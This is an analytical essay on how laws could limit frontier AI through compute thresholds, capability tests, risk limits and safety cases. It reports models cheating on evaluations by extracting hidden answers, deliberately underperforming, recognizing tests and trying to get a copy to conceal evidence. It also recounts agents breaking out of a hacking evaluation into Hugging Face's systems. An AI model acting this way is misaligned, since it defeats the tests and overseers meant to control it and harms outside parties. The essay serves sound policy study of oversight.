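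How much a developer gains by moving training abroad depends on what the law applies to. A limit on data centers in one country does not cover training runs in another, but a limit on models sold in that country applies wherever they were trained, just as American fuel standards apply to cars built in Japan and sold in the United States. The FRONTIER Act would cover any company in interstate or foreign commerce that trains a frontier model, so an American company could not avoid it by renting chips in Malaysia. A sales-based law does not cover a foreign company that uses its model only for its own research and never sells it in the country.

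Toner and Fist add that strict rules for large clusters of advanced chips would encourage developers to train on scattered or older chips, which would be much harder for governments to track. Export controls have similarly given Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips. A government that controls supply through one manufacturer loses some of that control when a second appears.

### Should compute only decide which models to examine?

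California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised one of the main objections to compute thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047, asking whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued the same year that existing thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Compute can therefore be a poor measure of risk if either link is weak.

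Like *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Transformer defends compute as a first filter. The government would test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities and restrict a model only if it failed. Without a filter, the government would have to run expensive tests on thousands of models that almost certainly pose no such danger, and small companies could not afford them. Other filters have worse problems. For example, nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release.

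The defenders of compute thresholds have the better argument about a capability's first appearance, because new capabilities usually emerge in one of the largest models, which a threshold would cover. But the threshold covers the capability only for a limited time. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations and the threshold is 10²⁶. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, developers can build an equivalent model below the threshold after about 18 months. If it improves sixfold a year, they can do so after about 11 months. A government could use that time to prepare, for instance by fixing the software flaws found with the first model, but it would then need another way to find the smaller models.

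This also explains why people who support thresholds disagree about whether to raise or lower them. Toner and Fist separate two meanings of "frontier": the most advanced models at any moment, and all models above some level of risk. A single threshold cannot define both groups for long. If it is meant to cover only the most advanced models, it should rise as the largest companies use more compute, or it will eventually cover many ordinary models. But it should fall as efficiency improves if it is meant to cover every model above a given level of risk.

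### Three ways to revise the number

A legislature can set the compute threshold by statute. Courts are less likely to overturn a statute than an agency's rule, but statutes are slow to amend. The final version of SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027, but it also required that training cost more than $100 million, and the agency could not have changed that figure. As *Legal Considerations* points out, compute has been getting cheaper for decades, so the cost condition could eventually have exempted very large models.

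An agency can act faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its chip limits within about a year and has changed its controls several times since. This speed burdens the companies involved. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) responds to complaints that only a small group of experts could understand the original rule, and it rejects requests for long notice periods because Chinese buyers could have used a six-month delay to stockpile equipment. An agency can also reverse itself. In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with limits on chips and on exports of some models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Four months later, under a new president, it announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

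Agencies can also be slow to update a limit. For over a decade, the United States measured computers for export in millions of theoretical operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that this metric overstated the scientific ability of ordinary systems by up to a factor of two and did not properly separate them from specialized supercomputers. People had suggested alternatives since 1999. Congress required a report 60 days before any change to the limit, and the United States also wanted agreement from the other countries in its export control group. Officials raised the main limit several times but repeatedly overlooked an old figure in another section of the regulations. The limit under the new formula started at 0.75 weighted teraflops and had risen to 70 by 2023.

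The third option is an automatic formula. The EPA's penalty for excess sulfur dioxide rises with inflation each year without a vote. A compute threshold could fall by a fixed factor each year, but the government publishes no index of AI efficiency on which to base that factor. If the formula divided the threshold by 6 each year but efficiency only tripled, the threshold after three years would be an eighth of what it should be. An early version of SB 1047 avoided choosing a factor by also covering any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, so its scope would have widened automatically as efficiency improved. However, developers and the state would have had to agree on how to measure performance.

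It would probably work best for the statute to set a default rate of change and let an agency correct it in either direction every year or two. British regulators do something similar when they fix a price formula for several years and then review it.

The FRONTIER Act would give its agency less freedom. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise that threshold by rule. Rep. Trahan's office mentions no power to lower it. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to spare companies that have fallen behind the leaders. But as efficiency improves, a new model as capable as today's 10²⁶ models could fall well below the threshold. Its developer would have no duties under the act, however dangerous the model was, unless Congress amended the law. Federal appliance law, by contrast, bars the Department of Energy from weakening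 a standard.

The one-way power would also affect lobbying, because developers could ask the agency for a higher threshold at any time, while anyone who wanted a lower one would have to persuade Congress. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, but the changes that Lau and colleagues describe concern state laws, incident reports, disclosure and audits, not the threshold.

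## Can a limit on AI capability be tested?

A compute threshold misses a small model that can do what only a large one could do two years earlier. A government could instead limit what a model can do, however its developer trained it. The agency would then need a capability test that could survive a challenge in court.

One candidate for the metric is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, used it in June to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, which was then OpenAI's flagship model. The group gives a model software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

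chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ]

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50 percent time horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and b measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 11.3 hours and b is 0.9, the model would succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks that take a person about 2.4 hours. If a law limited the "time horizon" without giving a success rate, people could argue over whether this model's horizon was 11.3 hours or 2.4 hours, almost a fivefold difference.

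### What the test procedure must fix

Suppose a law banned the release of any model with a 50 percent time horizon above 24 hours. The agency would have to settle at least these points in writing:

| Item | What the test procedure must state |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The kinds of work, the number of tasks of each length, and who may see them beforehand |
| Version | Whether testers use the model as sold or a version without its safeguards |
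| Tools | Whether the model may search the internet, run code, keep notes or work with copies of itself |
| Time and money | The most a model may spend on each task |
| Prompting and fine-tuning | How hard testers try to get the best performance, and whether they may train the model further |
| Scoring | What counts as finished work, and whether a program or a person decides |
| Runs | The number of attempts, and whether the average or the best one counts |
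| Cheating | What counts as cheating, who looks for it and how it affects the score |

A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. According to the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI reported that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 99.2 percent of the problems in a reverse engineering test within four attempts. If attempts were independent, a model that solved each problem 70 percent of the time would get about the same score, because 1 − 0.3⁴ is about 0.992. Success within four attempts may be the right measure for a rule about hacking, since a hacker can usually try again, but the average success rate per attempt is more useful for work that nobody checks.

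### A 24-hour limit and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests.

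METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last three columns below show how the imaginary 24-hour limit would apply under different rules about who has to prove what.

| How cheating counts | Time horizon (95 percent interval) | The estimate decides | Developer must prove the model is under | Agency must prove the model is over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | Legal | Banned | Legal |
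| Not at all (attempts dropped) | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Banned | Banned | Legal |
| As success | Over 270 hours (no interval given) | Banned | Banned | Unclear |

The verdict depends on the scoring rule, even when the model and its answers stay the same. It also depends on which side bears the burden of proof, because the first two intervals both include 24 hours. An AI agency could divide the burden between the two sides, as US appliance law does, but with intervals this wide it would rarely be able to prove a violation.

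More tasks would narrow the intervals. If the margin of error, measured as a ratio, shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, METR would need nearly three times as many tasks to lower the upper end of the first interval from 40 hours to 24. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the existing set as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The set therefore contains few tasks above the proposed limit, and METR had already warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

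Testing AI on longer tasks is expensive mainly because people have to do the tasks too. If three people attempt each of 50 tasks, and each attempt takes 24 hours at $100 an hour, their work costs $360,000. At 270 hours per attempt, it costs about $4 million. A frontier developer could afford either amount, but each 270-hour attempt would occupy a person for nearly seven working weeks, and the agency would have to recruit 150 people or wait much longer for the results.

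METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This suits research into what models can do without cheating, but it would be a poor choice for a legal limit because a developer could lower its model's score by letting it cheat. The agency could instead close the loophole, rerun the task, and count any unresolved attempt as a success, on the same principle as the Acid Rain Program's rule for missing data. It would also need to standardize the prompt, since METR believes the wording affects how often a model cheats.

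METR did not regard any of its three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded from other scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. This was a sensible use of expert judgment, but the objectivity requirement in US vehicle safety law would rule it out as a test of compliance. METR's confidentiality agreement also gave OpenAI's legal and communications staff the right to review its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and that the public should not treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.

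### One model, two scores

The software that runs a test can matter as much as how the test is scored. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple-looking games whose rules and goals the player has to discover without instructions. A program called a harness shows the model each position and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another in September 2026. A limit of 80 percent would have permitted the model with the first harness and banned it with the second.

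The standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model retains only the notes it saves. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long histories. Astra scored 96.7 percent with those features, even with its reasoning setting turned off. The best run with the standard harness cost about $26,000, while the run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $19,000, so a higher spending limit would not have made up for the standard harness's limitations.

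OpenAI had discovered the effect two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and eventually discarded its oldest moves too. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products.

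ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses. The standard one allows a fair comparison between companies, and the other measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. A safety limit should be based on results from the stronger set-up, because customers and criminals will use that one. But OpenAI looked for better settings because it wanted a higher score. If a high score made a model illegal, a developer would have a strong incentive to keep the weaker settings, and the agency's staff would have to search for the best set-up themselves.

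The search for the best harness could never be complete, because people keep improving harnesses after a model's release. A model that passed the legal test in January could therefore exceed the limit in June, even if the model itself had not changed. In another set-up, which let Astra run code, the model wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs for the games.

Careless reporting adds to the confusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9 percent was widely compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two came from different harnesses. The outlet admits making the same comparison.

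### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Some popular tests contain errors. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects. A model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI created this version in 2024, after three engineers independently reviewed each problem.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Many of the tests required a detail missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name. A model that solved every problem on the benchmark except those 82 would score about 84 percent, so a legal limit of 85 percent might never apply to a model that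 worked honestly.

The same audit also found a problem that could make scores too high. The benchmark's problems and solutions are public, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce parts of them from their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, it knew the name of a setting that the hidden tests required because it recalled a project's release notes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

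OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review backed by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30 percent. Leading models had reached 80.3 percent, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks. One reason is that some tests checked too little and accepted incomplete fixes. Another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, is that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after discovering this copying.

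OpenAI uses such results in its own safety decisions, so these errors already have consequences. A developer facing a ban would look much harder for them and challenge every faulty task its model had passed.

New, privately written tasks would prevent most leaks. But a developer that cannot see the test cannot be sure in advance that it complies, which was one of the Sixth Circuit's concerns about crash dummies. As a compromise, an agency could follow ARC Prize, which publishes 25 games for anyone to try and keeps a separate set for official scores. The agency could publish a few sample tasks, keep the rest secret and replace them regularly, but it would then have to show that each new set was as hard as the last.

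### Models that hold back

A capability limit gives a developer, and perhaps the model itself, a reason to underperform deliberately on tests, which researchers call "sandbagging". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes another experiment, in which researchers told models to hit a chosen lower score on a general-knowledge exam. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to underperform.

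The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, worked with Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR.AI to find out whether testers could catch models that deliberately underperform on tests (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). One team prepared five models. It trained two to underperform on certain tests and gave the three honest ones odd but harmless habits. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. It classified only one model correctly and accused all three honest ones of underperforming.

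The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They classified two of the five correctly, when random guessing would have got two or three right on average. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored every underperforming model to full strength, but the testers still made mistakes because the same training sometimes improved the honest models too.

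That weakness matters less for a capability limit than for an accusation of cheating. The agency needs to know what a model can do, and it can learn that without proving that the model was holding back. If a few examples also improve a model that was not holding back, a customer could often get the same improvement. The test procedure would need to specify the number of examples, because enough training would teach a model things it could not do before.

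Taylor and colleagues give good reasons for caution. They worked with only ten models, including those from a trial round, and used tests with clear right answers. Models that researchers train to underperform may also be easier to restore than a model that began underperforming without such training. Examples from a different test did not work, so the agency would need correct solutions to the same kind of task it was testing. Those are hard to find for a task that takes an expert several weeks, and impossible to find for one that nobody has solved.

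Researchers have also tried to detect deception by reading a model's internal activity with small programs called probes. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews this work and reports that the probes' performance varies from model to model and carries over poorly between types of deception.

*Propensities Please* (2026) proposes a simpler comparison. Testers give a model the same harmless questions twice, once plainly and once with a note presenting them as part of a dangerous-capability test. They also train the model on invented documents that support the note. A lower score with the note suggests that the model is holding back, even if the testers don't know its true ability. With 500 questions, a fall from 80 to 74 percent would be unlikely by chance. The method fails if the model realizes that the note is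 false.

None of these checks is designed to catch a company that trains its model to fail the tests. To detect this, AI Futures Project suggests fine-tuning the model on the tested tasks and having automated auditors read the company's research for signs of such training. It thinks the two measures together would probably expose the company.

### Models that recognize a test

Volkswagen's software could cheat because it recognized the laboratory test, and many AI models can now recognize when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models the records of 746 conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether someone needed the answer or would only score it.

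Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones.

These figures could be too high or too low. A direct question may prompt a model to notice clues it would otherwise ignore, and a model might also lie. The figures also depend on the choice of records, since all the models rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude as more like real use than conversations with its competitors. Li and colleagues recommend that testers publish a recognition score beside each safety result, so readers can judge how far to trust that result.

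A model that recognizes a test does not necessarily change its behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that remarked on being tested behaved much as they did otherwise, and other research that found recognizing a test and acting on that recognition to be separate abilities.

Evaluators still take the problem seriously. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, meaning inclined to pursue goals its developer did not intend. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the test results unreliable. Tests of behavior are more exposed to this problem than tests of skill, because a model can choose to behave well during a test but cannot solve problems beyond its ability. However,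 a model can fail a skill test on purpose and so appear to be under a capability limit that it exceeds.

Even a clean record would be ambiguous, because a model could have learned to hide its misbehavior. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behavior. METR might worry more if future models seemed to misbehave much less. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

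### The evaluation that broke out

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and published a report in August. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorized. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

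This test harmed a company that had no part in it, whereas a failed crash test destroys a car that the tester owns. The scoring probably contributed, because an agent pushed to score well can do better by studying the scorer. A legal limit would increase the danger in one respect. To measure a model's full capability, testers should remove its safeguards, give it good tools and push it hard, and each of these steps makes an escape more harmful.

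The test procedure would therefore have to cover containment as well as measurement. At a minimum, testers would need a network with no route to the internet, live monitoring of what the agents do and say to one another, and the authority to stop a run at once. The law would also have to specify who pays if a required test injures someone outside the test.

OpenAI later built a test based on the incident, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The improvement is encouraging, but testers should not relax their containment because of it, since the result comes from the company's own test of a failure it already knew about.

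### Thresholds that developers set themselves

Several developers already use capability thresholds without any law requiring a cap. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development.

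On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on the model unless that work met stricter controls. On September 1 it named Astra its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full capabilities for a small group of testers.

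The Critical level worked as a trigger for safeguards rather than as a ban. OpenAI could act before it had proof, whereas a court might not let an agency impose a large penalty without it. However, OpenAI wrote the definition, judged whether its own model met it and decided what should follow. It also had a strong commercial reason to release Astra.

Test scores alone could not have settled the question. Willison reports that Astra scored 100 percent and 42.4 percent on two tests of the ability to exploit software flaws, compared with 78.5 and 30.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did better on both, but neither test has a threshold score that separates High from Critical. Once a model gets a perfect score, the test also cannot measure how much more the model could do.

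Governments can influence a release without a formal limit. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed the US government the models' capabilities before the June launch. At the government's request, it first released the models to a small group of partners and told officials who those partners were. Outsiders could not check which capability had caused the concern, or whether another company's model would have been treated the same way.

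### A date instead of a score

AI Futures Project proposes a limit that would avoid most of these measurements. Companies could use a model for AI research only if its training had ended at least nine months earlier, but they could still sell their newest models to the public. This limit would be an alternative to requiring companies to reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research.

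The group argues that this rule would delay the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage research or to shape its successor to share its goals. The group also says outsiders would get to use a new model before it started to speed up research inside the company, which would give society more warning of what was coming.

The rule would matter most if progress were fast. Suppose the newest model has a time horizon of 100 hours. If time horizons double every four months, a nine-month-old model has a horizon of about 21 hours. If they double only once a year, its horizon is about 59 hours. People who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development could accept the rule, since they would expect it to restrict companies only slightly.

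A developer's records can show when a training run ended, but the law would have to define the end, because companies often train a model further after its release. If every update restarted the nine months, a company that fixed a security problem would lose the use of its model, but if updates did not count, a company could add new abilities to an old model. A better harness would not count as training, however much it improved the model's results.

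Auditors would also need to decide what counts as AI research. The rule would clearly cover using a model to design a training method but not to debug a company's billing system. The harder case is software that serves both customers and researchers, which engineers may also use the model to improve. AI Futures Project believes that auditors could learn to draw this line. The organization would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop these exemptions if companies abused them.

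The date also sets no upper limit on capability, since a dangerous model becomes available for research after nine months whether or not anyone has learned to control it. The group considered a limit based on a capability score instead, but called it more complicated. It added in a note that one country acting alone could keep a fixed score limit only if the limit were fairly high.

### Capabilities narrow enough for a rule

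It is easier to prove by testing that a model can do something than that it cannot. If a model breaks into a sealed copy of a bank's software, the bank's engineers can repeat the attack to confirm it. If the model fails 300 times, they can conclude only that its success rate under those conditions is probably below 1 percent (by the statistical rule of three). An attacker who made 10,000 attempts could still succeed up to 100 times, or could raise the success rate with a better harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. A rule is therefore easier to enforce if a demonstrated ability triggers duties than if a developer must prove that an ability is absent.

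Hacking is probably the AI capability best suited to a testable limit. Testers can copy real software with flaws unknown to the public into a sealed network and have a program check whether the model gained access. Short software tasks are also suitable if engineers review the hidden tests and the limit is well inside the range the tasks cover. Both kinds of test can give a clear result in days, and an agency can replace their contents when they leak.

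Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is harder, because no responsible tester can have it do so. Testers have to use exam questions or harmless laboratory work instead, and it is uncertain how well the results predict a model's usefulness in a real attack. Such results can justify closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards, but they are weak grounds for a precise legal limit.

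General competence at open-ended work cannot yet be tested well enough to support a rule. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe how Anthropic let Claude run a vending machine. An improved version did much better in the company's own offices, but that result did not predict its performance at The Wall Street Journal, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. They argue that the performance measures in the EU's AI Act (accuracy, consistency and robustness) suit such agents poorly.

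*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes limiting a model's "agency", measured by how rigid its preferences are, how independently it works and how persistently it pursues a goal. Regulators could set a lower limit for a model used in a power grid than for a research assistant, regardless of the model's intelligence. The idea is attractive because an able model that stops to ask for permission may be safer than a weaker one that does not. But the measurement would use probes of the model's internal activity, and Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested whether those probes can measure agency.

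Automated AI research, the capability that AI Futures Project most wants to slow down, is also one of the hardest to test. A real project can take months, its value may become clear only when someone trains the next model, and experts can disagree about how much the AI contributed. An agency could test parts of the work, such as writing experimental code or reproducing a published result, but it could not tell from the combined scores whether a model can do the whole job.

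## Could the law limit risk itself?

Governments limit compute or capability because they expect both to correlate with harm. A law could instead limit expected harm, which an analyst calculates by multiplying the probability of each bad outcome by its size and adding up the results.

Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One keeps its model in a sealed network, monitors everything it does and has rehearsed shutting it down. The other does none of this. A compute cap or a capability limit treats them alike, but a risk limit could stop the careless company and let the careful one continue.

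AI Futures Project thinks a risk limit is probably the best of its four options for slowing AI research, if a government could run it well. The group expects a company would accept a training method ten times less efficient if it produced a safer model, because that would lower the company's assessed risk. If a company caught a model trying to pass its goals to its successor, withdrawing the model would help more than slowing research, and a risk limit would reward that withdrawal.

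No instrument measures this kind of risk. The worst outcomes have never happened, and even a long record without them would prove little about how likely they are. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has decades of data on pumps and valves, and it still treats its numerical safety targets as goals rather than enforceable limits.

### One percent a month

AI Futures Project gives the example of a limit requiring each company to keep the existential risk it creates below 1 percent a month. It uses "existential risk" to mean the chance that AI permanently takes control from humanity, possibly causing extinction.

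The example covers the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all intellectual work. The group assumes that, at full speed, this period would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It also assumes that a risk limit could reduce that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies would share that risk.

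The group does not show how it gets from these figures to 1 percent, but a simple calculation comes close. If each of three companies creates the same risk r every month for 18 months, humanity has to survive 54 company-months:

(1 − r)⁵⁴ = 1 − 0.40

r ≈ 0.0094, or about 1 percent

With the 75 percent figure, the same formula gives about 2.5 percent a month.

The answer depends on how long the period lasts, and a risk limit would probably lengthen it. If the companies took 30 months, a constant 1 percent a month would add up to a 60 percent chance of takeover. To keep the total at 40 percent, the monthly limit would have to fall below 0.6 percent. A law would therefore need to limit the total as well as the monthly figure. The group also expects less risk early in the period and more later, so it would set the monthly maximum above the average.

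The 40 percent figure is an estimate of what the United States could achieve alone, not of what people would accept. The group would tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. It calls its example "enormously high" and compares it with US aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A 1 percent risk over a 730-hour month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash. The group still thinks companies might find the limit extremely difficult to meet.

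### Averaging the assessors

The government would appoint several outside assessors and give each the same access to a company as an employee has. They would estimate the risk from the company's operations over a coming period, because a penalty imposed after an irreversible disaster would be useless. The company's official risk figure would be a weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights used for every company.

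Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2, 1 and 4 percent, and the government gives them weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent. The weighted average is 1.2 percent, which is over the limit. If the government moves ten points of weight from the third assessor to the second, the average falls to 0.9 percent and the company complies. Using the same weights for every company prevents officials from adjusting them to punish one company, but whoever chooses the assessors and weights would still largely decide the result.

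It would also be hard to find out which assessor was right. A company with a true risk of 1 percent a month has an 89 percent chance of getting through a year without disaster, compared with 54 percent for a company with a monthly risk of 5 percent. By the rule of three, three companies would need more than eight years without a takeover to confirm a monthly risk below 1 percent. An agency could instead score assessors on how well they predict lesser events, such as models escaping from test environments, much as the NRC studies near misses. Estimating the chance of a takeover from those events would still require judgment.

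AI Futures Project concedes several weaknesses. One is that a takeover would probably happen gradually, so the law would have to define when it had occurred. The law could set the threshold early, such as when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data center, or late, such as after more than a billion people have died. The group prefers an early threshold because a government could still act at that point, but admits that it would be vaguer and harder to agree on.

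The scheme also needs competent assessors, and existing outside reports, such as METR's, do not estimate risk in numbers. Companies would press assessors to find that their models were safe. If the assessors gave in, the scheme could replace compute rules that are harder to game. An assessment of one company's near-term risk may also leave out the danger from competitors that steal or copy its models, and may do little to encourage safety research that takes years to produce results.

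### The argument behind the number

Assessors would base their estimates on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a model will not copy itself out of the company's network in the next three months. The company might argue that the model lacks the necessary skill, that the network would block an attempt, and that staff would notice one in time. Its evidence could be capability evaluations, the results of staged attacks and records of drills.

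AI Futures Project would also expect contingency plans, such as what to do if a training run produces a more capable model than the company predicted. Assessors can challenge each step of the argument separately, unlike a bare percentage. But they would face the measurement problems already described, since a model that deliberately fails a test can appear to lack a skill.

Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. A safety case can still be wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft, but an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed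 the hazard that destroyed it.

### Certifying a failure rate

Some AI systems fail often enough in testing for an agency to measure their risk. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) point out that the EU's AI Act and other frameworks call for developers to keep risk acceptable but set neither a numerical limit nor a method for proving compliance. They propose a two-stage certificate.

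In the first stage, a public authority sets the acceptable failure rate, δ, and defines the range of conditions, ε, in which the system must work. Developers can help define the conditions but cannot choose the failure rate. Levy and Perl consider choosing that rate a value judgment, like setting a speed limit, which accepts some accidents in exchange for faster travel.

In the second stage, the developer tests the system against those figures. Levy and Perl use the example of a car that brakes automatically when its camera detects a pedestrian:

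1. Testers take a random sample of images in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian.
2. They make many altered versions of each image, adding glare, scratches on the lens or electronic noise.
3. For each version, they record how much confidence the system has in the most likely wrong answer.
4. They check whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and transform the scores if they do not. They then use the curve to estimate how often an alteration would cause a mistake.
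5. They average the estimates for all the images and add a margin for sampling error.

The system passes if the result is at most δ. Testers do not need to see inside the model, and anyone with access to it can repeat the test. An authority can also divide the total among types of failure, weighting each by how often drivers encounter it. For example, scratched lenses might cause many mistakes but be rare, while electronic noise is always present.

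The amount of testing depends heavily on the limit. Levy and Perl calculate the margin with a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality. To keep the margin below m, with a probability α of being wrong, testers need this many images:

n = ln(1/α) ÷ (2m²)

If α is 1 percent and the limit is one failure in 100 images, the formula requires at least 23,000 images. Levy and Perl's example uses the aviation limit of one failure in a billion operating hours. Even if that meant one failure in a billion images, the formula would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very cautious, but they do not calculate this number.

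Researchers have checked the method on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 300 artificial neurons, small enough that a computer can calculate the exact failure rate. The estimates differed from the exact rates by less than 1 percent. This supports using the method for fairly loose limits, but provides little evidence that it would work for a limit of one in a billion. The braking example is only a proof of concept, and Levy and Perl call for a trial on a real system.

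The method suits image classifiers and other systems with well-defined inputs, but it often fails for language models. When testers add typing errors to a sentence, the model's scores often do not follow a bell curve, so the testers cannot issue a valid certificate. The estimates may still be good (in one check the method gave 94.44 percent and the true figure was 94.61), but they have no mathematical guarantee. The method usually works better when testers replace words with others of similar meaning.

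The certificate also excludes deliberate attacks and conditions outside the agreed range. A hacker's search for the one prompt that defeats a model's safeguards cannot be treated as random noise. The method could therefore help an agency regulate brakes, but it cannot yet quantify the chance that a frontier model contributes to a catastrophe.

### Leashes and guardrails

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that fixed limits should not be the main tool for regulating AI in general. They use "guardrails" to mean both prescriptive rules and numerical performance limits. Guardrails work when products are similar and their dangers are well understood. AI systems differ in design, training data and use, and the same general-purpose model can write software, give medical advice or talk to a distressed teenager.

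A fixed rule can also fail to prevent the harm it targets. A regulator might ban developers from using race as a variable, but a model could still discriminate by using zip codes, which often correlate with race. The ban might also stop developers from detecting that discrimination.

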